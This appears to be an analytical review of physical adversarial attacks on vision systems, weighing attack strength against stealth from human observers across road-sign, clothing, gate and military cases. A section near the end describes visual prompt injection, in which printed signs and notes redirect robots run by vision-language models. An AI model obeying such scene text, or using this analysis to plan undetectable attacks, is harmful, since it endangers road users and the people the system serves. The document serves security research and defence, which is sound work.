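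*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses diffusion to attack a newer target, models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its patch froze the robots 82% of the time on average when the attacker knew the model's inner workings, and 67% when the attacker didn't. A control patch made without the adversarial optimisation froze them 25% of the time. The paper measures naturalness with image metrics, including the colour difference across the patch's edge and the smoothness of its interior. These metrics describe how well a patch blends in, but they don't measure whether it belongs in the scene.

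Other papers vary one setting and report how both attack success and stealth change. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, stronger artificial damage to a road sign raised attack success and lowered SSIM. The paper also collected human ratings, but this comparison uses only SSIM. *IAP*, which makes faint patches, found that a heavier penalty for visible changes made the patches harder to see and reduced attack success only slightly.

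*IAP* also found that increasing patch size from 2% to 14% of the image raised the success rate from 72% to 99%. The larger patches were also less perceptible because the change was spread more thinly. This is unlikely to hold for a bright sticker, which people will notice sooner if it is bigger.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They concluded that natural-looking patches are hard to stop mainly because they differ from the patches that defences have learned from. A natural-looking patch may therefore be weaker than a conspicuous one against an undefended detector but stronger against a defended one. This advantage may not last, because training on more varied patches improved existing defences, and attackers who design around a defence can often bypass it whether or not their patch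 looks natural.

### What must a fair comparison hold fixed?

Several things besides appearance affect attack strength, often by more than the gaps in the 2021 table. The examples all come from the dog patch and AdvCaT, with their appearance unchanged or nearly so.

| What changed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Dog patch enlarged from 20% to 25% of the person's box | Average precision fell from 17% to 6% |
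| Placement | Dog patch shifted at random from its usual position | Average precision rose from 9% to 30% |
| Target model | AdvCaT made for Faster R-CNN, tested on YOLOv3 instead | Success fell from 99% to 28% |
| Viewing conditions | Wearer of the dog patch turning instead of facing the camera, outdoors | Detection rose from 51% to 82% |
| Optimisation | AdvCaT made with simulated cloth movement instead of without | Physical success rose from 19% to 86% |

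If a paper compares a natural patch covering 25% of the body with a garish one covering 20%, the extra area alone could make up for all the attack strength lost by looking natural. Holding the area constant is harder with programs that enlarge a patch whenever the search stalls, such as the one in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026). Success rates from these programs mean little unless the final patch sizes are also reported.

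The cleanest way to measure this loss is to run the same program with and without the naturalness restriction, changing nothing else. Researchers can get close to this by building on shared code. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) starts from the program by Thys and colleagues, uses the same detector and pedestrian photographs, and adds a step that groups neighbouring pixels. Comparing its patches with ones made without that step would isolate the step's effect.

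Equal effort is harder to define, because a restricted search may settle while an unrestricted one is still improving. Giving both the same number of steps can therefore favour the natural patch. A fairer comparison runs both searches until they stop improving, repeats each the same number of times from different starting points, and reports the average as well as the best result.

There is also a case for letting the area vary. *The Outline of Deception* points out that an attacker who accepts any pattern can use a smaller patch and has more choice about where to put it. A garish coin-sized sticker might escape notice more often than a natural-looking plate-sized one. To find out, researchers would compare the strongest artifacts of each kind that people notice equally often.

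### Drawing the curve

Once the conditions match, a researcher can plot each artifact's attack strength against its stealth. The following example uses invented numbers for six artifacts with the same area and position, tested against the same detector. Stealth is the share of trials in which no observer acts against the artifact.

| Artifact | Strength | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| A, bright unrestricted patch | 90% | 20% |
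| B, cartoon | 80% | 55% |
| C, band logo | 66% | 68% |
| D, floral print | 60% | 80% |
| E, faint check | 20% | 95% |
| F, blurred animal | 50% | 50% |

F is both weaker and less stealthy than B, so no attacker who cares only about strength and stealth would choose it. The other five form the curve. Moving from A to B loses 10 points of strength and gains 35 of stealth, which is a good trade for most purposes. Moving from D to E loses 40 points of strength and gains 15 of stealth. The amount of strength lost by making an artifact look more natural therefore varies along the curve.

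In the simulated results for AdvCaT, the two tiled patches and AdvTexture are in F's position at the 0.1 threshold, because AdvCaT was both stronger and more natural-looking than all three. At 0.5, AdvTexture is back on the curve because it is half a point stronger than AdvCaT. A difference that small could be noise, so a good plot would show the margin of error in both directions.

### Can a single score replace the curve?

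The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, by Wei, Tang and colleagues, combines six scores, each from 0 to 1, into a single score called hiPAA.

hiPAA = 0.3 × effectiveness + 0.2 × robustness + 0.2 × stealthiness + 0.1 × aesthetics + 0.1 × practicability + 0.1 × economics

Effectiveness is the proportional fall in the model's accuracy, taken from each attack's own paper. Robustness counts how many of six variables, such as lighting and distance, the attack accounts for. Economics reflects the cost of materials.

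The other three scores come from 30 adults. The researchers taught them about physical adversarial attacks and the evaluation, then had them rate each method from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). This training meant they judged as informed inspectors. The instruction for stealth was only "Rate the stealthiness," so each rater had to decide whose attention the artifact should escape. Four patches for infrared cameras scored a perfect 1.00 for stealth but only about 0.26 for aesthetics. Perhaps the raters were thinking of the heat pattern, which nobody can see, rather than the material stuck to someone's clothes.

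The dog patch and UPC show how much the weights matter.

| Component | Dog patch | UPC |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Robustness | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Stealthiness | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Aesthetics | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Practicability | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Economics | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| **Total, published weights** | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| **Total, stealth's weight moved to effectiveness** | 0.69 | 0.80 |

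The dog patch scores higher than the other artifact with the published weights, but lower if stealth's weight of 0.2 is moved to effectiveness. Moving 0.09 is enough to reverse the order. Appearance also counts for more than stealth's weight alone, because each artifact got nearly the same mark for aesthetics as for stealth, and those two components together carry as much weight as effectiveness.

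The ranking depends on which experiment the effectiveness scores come from, and this is a bigger problem than the choice of weights. UPC's 0.93 is based on accuracy figures from the paper by Huang and colleagues, who designed their patterns for trousers, sweaters and masks. When Hu, Kung and colleagues tested UPC as a single patch on photographs, it did no better against Faster R-CNN than a grey square. Using their results for that detector would give UPC about 0.38 for effectiveness and the dog patch 0.58, and the dog patch would then rank higher with either set of weights. This test does put UPC at a disadvantage, because UPC was meant to cover more of the body.

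Wei and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. They write that fixed weights won't suit every use, suggest weights that adapt to the scenario, and advise caution about effectiveness scores from different tasks.

A single score is still useful. The survey covers 86 methods, and few readers will study six numbers for each. A company can use a rough score to shortlist attacks to test its cameras against. A score also discourages researchers from improving one quality while ignoring the rest. One attack on image classifiers scored 1.00 for effectiveness but 0.17 for robustness, and its total of 0.57 makes that imbalance easy to notice. Readers can also dispute published weights, which they can't do when someone compares photographs and success rates by instinct and leaves the weights unstated.

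But a weighted sum lets strength make up for a complete lack of stealth, which real observers may not allow. With equal weights, the invented artifact A scores 55 out of 100, although observers act against it in 80% of trials. If strength and stealth are independent, a more meaningful score is the chance that the attack works and nobody acts:

strength × stealth = 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

D ranks first on this score, with 0.48. But the formula requires a measurement of how often particular observers act, and a naturalness rating can't replace that.

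A weighted sum can also miss useful artifacts. No choice of weights puts C first, because either B or D always scores higher. Yet C is the strongest option for an attacker who needs at least 65% stealth. How much stealth an attack needs depends on the scenario, but researchers who publish only a total apply one weighting to every scenario.

*MVPatch* (2023) scores naturalness and transferability (how well a patch works on other detectors) separately, which avoids this. Researchers who want a single total can calculate it from the curve and print it beside the curve, since readers can't recover the curve's points from the total alone.

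## When does a realistic attacker need stealth?

An attacker has no reason to weaken an attack to make it look natural if nobody is there to see the object, or if a cruder method would work before anyone reacted. Gilmer and colleagues made this case in 2018, when many papers assumed that attackers had to be subtle. Their main example was an attacker who wants self-driving cars to run a stop sign. The attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every camera, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Computing a subtle pattern for the sign takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on the cars' actual software.

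Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker's changes would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They recommend that security papers start from at least one real system and derive the attacker's limits from it. The limits they consider range from very strict to none.

| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may produce | Example |
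|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A version nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Any change that keeps the content | An illegally streamed boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise at a guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam email |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone by its face recognition |

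The stop-sign attacker belongs near the bottom of the table, because nothing stops the attacker from making large changes to the sign. Gilmer and colleagues add that self-driving cars have to cope anyway with signs that blow over in the wind and pedestrians with road signs on their shirts. A car that handles these cases safely is at less risk from both crude and subtle attacks.

This comparison covers how easily each method fools a car, but not what happens afterwards. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer.

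### Reasons to be subtle

Delayed discovery is probably the best reason for an attacker to want stealth. Human drivers need stop signs too, so someone will soon report one that has fallen over, while a few stickers might stay up for weeks. That matters to an attacker who wants to affect many cars or doesn't know when the target will pass. It matters much less to one who does know and can put a bag over the sign a minute beforehand. Garish stickers could also last as long as faint ones if drivers dismiss them as vandalism.

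Deniability is a weaker reason for stealth in attacks on road signs, because whoever put up the stickers has usually left before anyone could question them. A fallen sign may also arouse less suspicion than stickers in odd places, since wind and careless drivers knock signs down too. Deniability matters more to people who carry the adversarial object with them. Someone in a patterned shirt can say that they liked the shirt, though an investigator could test the pattern on the camera's software and compare it with ordinary prints. Cruder methods are available here too, such as the fake mud on the number plate that Gilmer and colleagues suggest for drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras.

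An adversarial sign, unlike a fallen one, can also affect machines without affecting people. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's camera system. The changes were tailored to be less perceptible to people. An attacker might want this selectivity to discredit one company's cars or to avoid hurting other drivers. But a bright pattern is just as selective if people can still read the speed limit under it. Stealth helps only by making those people less likely to report the pattern. Selectivity can also work against the attacker, because a human driver in the targeted car can read the sign and correct the car's mistake.

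The last reason for stealth is that an attacker may want to use the same pattern repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who can collect examples of an attack can train a new model on them, so an attacker with a good pattern has a motive to keep it secret. Hiding the pattern from passers-by protects the secret only partly, because a company may discover it by investigating why its cars keep missing a sign, even if no driver found the sign odd. Secrecy also matters less to an attacker who can easily compute new patterns.

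### What do real attackers do?

These reasons explain why an attacker might want subtlety, but they don't show how often attackers want it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incidents that involved adversarial examples.

They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses machine learning to recognise fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

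In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, because time costs money. Yet of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

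This supports Gilmer and colleagues' view that attackers choose the easiest method that works. But phishers target many people at once, and someone who wants to get past one particular camera may be willing to put in more effort. The search for incidents was also least likely to find the stealthiest attacks, because a victim who doesn't recognise an attack can't report it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

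Militaries have since made conspicuous physical attempts to confuse vision software in war. Satellite images from 2023 clearly show tyres that Russia laid across the wings of its bombers. A senior US military technologist later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored pictures, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. She said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings, Business Insider reported. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* describes how Russian forces in Ukraine have also painted vehicles in vivid patterns that resemble the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships.

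### Four scenarios

The value of stealth depends mostly on who is watching and what they can do about it.

| Scenario | Who might notice | How long they look | What happens if they do | Stealth is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road sign | Drivers, pedestrians, road workers | Seconds for a driver, minutes for a worker | Someone cleans or replaces the sign | Useful if the attack must last, irrelevant if it takes a minute |
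| Patterned clothing under unattended cameras | Passers-by, and perhaps an investigator later | Seconds, or hours with a recording | Usually nothing at the time | Mostly irrelevant, but useful against a later review |
| Accessory at a staffed face-recognition gate | A guard a few metres away | Seconds to a minute | The guard stops the wearer | Essential |
| Vehicle camouflage seen from the air | Drone operators and image analysts | Seconds live, or hours with a recording | An operator attacks, or analysts update the software | Irrelevant against software alone, essential if people also choose targets |

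Clothing is the easiest case for the attacker. *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras* (Edwards, 2026) says the artist Simon Weckert's "digital camouflage" shirt looks like "an extremely loud Hawaiian shirt". Koebler (2026) describes watching it in action in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. An artist or protester may even want people to ask about such a shirt, or about the openly patterned clothes and car wraps by the security researcher Bill Swearingen that Tsui (2026) describes in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. An attacker also has less need for stealth in a shop without staff, the setting for *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), because no employee is there to be suspicious. A thief would still have to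 worry about other customers and anyone who watched the recording after stock went missing.

When people check a machine's answers, an object that fools only the machine is of little use to an attacker, however ordinary it looks. Suppose an attacker at a staffed gate wears adversarial glasses to pass as an authorised employee, and the guard sees nothing odd about the glasses. Gilmer and colleagues note that the guard may have instructions to compare the visitor with the photograph that the software has matched. That photograph shows somebody else, so the attack would fail. Similarly, if a camera misreads an altered number plate and the wrong person gets a ticket, that person can challenge it, and someone will look at the picture.

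Phishing is an even clearer case, because the human observer is the victim. A page that gets past the detector still fails unless its reader believes it, so Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) investigated how people respond to such pages in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*

Vivid stripes may make a truck harder for software to recognise from the air but easier for a human operator to spot, so painting them makes sense only if the crew fears the software more. AI experts told Chapple that any vivid pattern is effective only for a short time. Analysts can photograph the trucks and add the pictures to the training data. Tyres on a bomber have the same weakness. Although no person needs to be watching when the missile arrives, analysts may have had months to study the satellite images.

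### How exposure adds up

Suppose each passer-by has a 5% chance of noticing an artifact on a road sign, a 20% chance of then suspecting interference, and a 10% chance of then reporting it. By the chain from noticing to acting, the chance that a given person reports it is

p = 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If n people pass and react independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

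If each person who passes an artifact independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is about 10% for 100 people and 95% for 3,000. To keep it below 5% for 1,000 people, the attacker would need a report rate of about 1 in 20,000 per person. An artifact that would go unreported for an afternoon on a country lane might therefore be reported within a morning on a busy street.

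The same numbers give a rough way to compare a subtle attack with a crude one. If every passer-by is a driver, about 1/p drivers pass on average before the first report. If the attack works on a share s of their cars, it fools about s/p cars in that time. Suppose a sticker with the 0.1% report rate works on 5% of cars, and a fallen sign fools every car but has a 5% report rate. Then:

Sticker: 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 cars

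Fallen sign: 1 / 0.05 = 20 cars

Although the sticker is much less reliable, it does better because it stays up long enough for 1,000 drivers to pass instead of 20. An attacker who has one target and knows when it will arrive should still choose the fallen sign.

Real observers are not independent. They share the same street, light and local habits, and the attacker doesn't know in advance how they will react. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone in the area takes the artifact for ordinary street art and nobody reports it, and a 50% chance that each person reports it at twice the original rate. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a report over 1,000 people falls to

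0.5 × (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

Repeat visits have a similar effect. If the 1,000 passages are 100 commuters who each pass ten times, and anyone who ignores the artifact on the first day keeps ignoring it, the chance is only about 10%. But commuters might become curious on a later day, which would raise the chance.

Observers influence each other too. Of 1,000 passers-by in the example, about ten become suspicious and one makes a report. If one of the ten stops to photograph the artifact or posts a picture online, others will start looking for it, and the chance of a report rises. But people in a crowd may also each assume that someone else has already called, which lowers the chance. The 63% is therefore a reference point, and the actual chance may be higher or lower.

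Routine inspection can matter more than all of this. The trained inspector in the earlier invented example had about a 34% chance of finding and reporting a faint mark, so one visit from her is as risky for the attacker as about 420 ordinary passers-by. Adding that visit to the 1,000 passers-by raises the chance of a report from 63% to 76%. If a road crew washes every sign on the first of the month, a sticker that comes off in the wash will be gone by then whether or not anyone suspects it, so the attacker gains nothing from making it stealthy enough to fool drivers for longer.

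### What tests on real cars imply

How long an artifact must stay up also depends on the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding attacks against four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Of the 30 combinations they tried of car, sign, attack method and the model used to compute the pattern, 28 never worked. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car model, and each worked in all three of its trials.

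An attacker who uses such a sticker has to wait for a car of the right model. If that model makes up 1 in 200 cars on the road (an invented figure), an average of 200 drivers will see the sticker before it can work once. At the 0.1% report rate, there is about an 18% chance that one of them reports it. The earlier comparison also reverses, because the sticker now fools only 0.005 / 0.001 = 5 cars before the first report, compared with 20 for the fallen sign. Poor reliability on real cars makes stealth more important for attackers who still use a sticker, but it also gives most attackers a reason to use something else.

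Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars remember signs. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it has driven past the sign's position. A real sign that the researchers showed for one second and then hid was still in the car's memory a minute later. So an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment of the approach, while a fake sign has to work only once. If x is the chance of success in each period long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and there are m such periods, then in the simplest version of their model:

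Hiding a sign: xᵐ

Showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Wang and colleagues estimate that a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speed, and that a car can memorise it within one second. If each attempt to fool the car has a 50% chance of success (x = 50%) and there are five attempts (m = 5), hiding a sign succeeds only 3% of the time because it must work on every attempt. A fake sign succeeds 97% of the time because it has to work only once.

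A hiding attack may need more stealth than a fake sign because it has to stay on the real sign throughout the approach, when any driver can see it too. A fake sign might need to be visible for only a second before the attacker removes it, so almost nobody would have time to notice it, even if it looked unnatural. But the attacker would have to be nearby to show and remove it, and people might notice the attacker instead.

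### Signs that anyone can read

Some newer robots and vehicles use vision-language models to decide what to do, and these models can mistake text in the scene for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this with a readable sign. The attacker can't hide the sign, since its letters have to be clear enough for a camera to read, but can hide its purpose, because people assume that signs are meant for people.

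In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed printed signs in view of a small robotic vehicle with an obstacle in front of it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o made the decisions, it chose to drive on in about 90% of tests with a sign and 4% without one. The attacker they imagine either owns the sign's location, such as a rooftop where a drone might land, or uses a removable display and deletes the message afterwards. On a private rooftop, hardly anyone may see the sign. On a street, Burbano and colleagues write, people who understand the sign can easily report it. They therefore also tested signs in other languages. These worked too, but using another language only helps the attacker where few people can read it.

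A sign can also have an ordinary purpose. In one test from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an edited street scene contained a billboard with a direction on it, and the model turned even though its user had told it to drive ahead. Nobody on the street would suspect such a billboard, and because its owner might not even have intended the effect, an attacker could deny intending it. In another scene, the same unprotected model ignored a real road-closure sign, so ignoring all text is not a safe defence for a car.

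Other signs may make people suspicious. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested 20 kinds of printed note on a table where a robot was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. The notes achieved the attacker's aim in 27%, 29% and 5% of trials on the three models tested. Some resembled ordinary workplace labels. Others posed as official instructions to the robot, and notes of this type worked on all three models. A colleague who read one would probably wonder who had put it there, so the attacker may again have to choose between effectiveness and stealth. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

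Unlike stickers, these attacks can also be detected through the model's written explanation, which mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. A note that looks innocent on the table could therefore be obvious to anyone who reads the robot's log, or to a second program that checks it. Samarakoon and colleagues found that having the system verify its decisions in a second step stopped 85 to 100% of attacks, depending on the model. Covering all text in the picture stopped every attack, but a robot that has to read labels can't use this defense.

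### What should a threat model say about observers?

Threat models often describe the camera in detail. For example, *AdvScene* (2026) considers changes in a camera's distance, horizontal and vertical angle, position and surroundings. People near the artifact deserve a similar description, and the scenarios above suggest what it should contain:

1. Who could see the artifact, including anyone who watches the camera feed, reviews recordings, reads logs or checks the machine's answers.
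2. How many people pass, how far away they are, how long each one looks, and how long the artifact and any equipment stay in place.
3. What these people are doing, what they know about such attacks, and how often someone inspects the object.
4. What they can do, how quickly, and what it would cost the attacker.
5. Which step has to fail (noticing, suspecting or acting) and how often the attacker can afford for it not to.
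6. Whether people must still be able to read or recognise the object.
7. Why the attacker wouldn't use a simpler method.

Without these details, a claim about stealth is hard to check. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* explains its choice of a patch by saying that papers, tablets and posters "readily blend into everyday surroundings". A poster on a wall does, but the attacker in this threat model wears the patch in front of a surveillance camera. A person with a poster on their chest blends in at a protest but stands out in a bank. The paper suggests a T-shirt as a stealthier carrier, which would suit more places, but not all.

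A specific threat model also shows what evidence a claim of stealth needs. Suppose a sticker has to stay on a sign for a week on a road with 500 drivers a day, and the attacker will accept a 50% chance that someone reports it. If the 3,500 drivers react independently, each can have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting it. To confirm that rate directly, a study would need about 15,000 participants and no reports. Researchers would do better to estimate separately the chances that a driver notices the sticker, suspects it once noticed, and reports it once suspected, then multiply them, as long as each estimate comes from people in the relevant situation.

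### How wrong assumptions misdirect defences

If researchers overstate stealth, defenders may conclude that people can't help detect attacks. A road authority might pay for software that detects adversarial patches when it could get more protection from a phone number on the back of each sign and a crew that knows what to look for. Defenders may also focus on exotic attacks and neglect ordinary failures. Gilmer and colleagues doubt the value of a stop-sign classifier that resists faint adversarial changes but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs, which cars encounter every day. Companies did not seem to be overreacting in 2020. In an industry survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), physical adversarial examples resonated with respondents but did not rank high among their concerns.

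Understating stealth is dangerous in a different way, because defenders may rely on people who aren't really watching. Suppose an artifact fools a gate's face-recognition software 80% of the time, and the building's manager assumes the guard will stop 90% of the people who wear it. The manager then expects attackers to get in 8% of the time. But if the guard is looking for knives and stops only 30% of wearers, attackers get in 56% of the time. Carmakers can make the same mistake by relying on drivers to spot stickers.

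According to *IAP*, many recent defences find adversarial patches by looking for regions that stand out. These defences work well against attackers who don't care about being seen, who may be the most common kind. But a defence tested only on garish patches offers little assurance at a staffed gate, where an attacker has good reason to use a patch that doesn't stand out.
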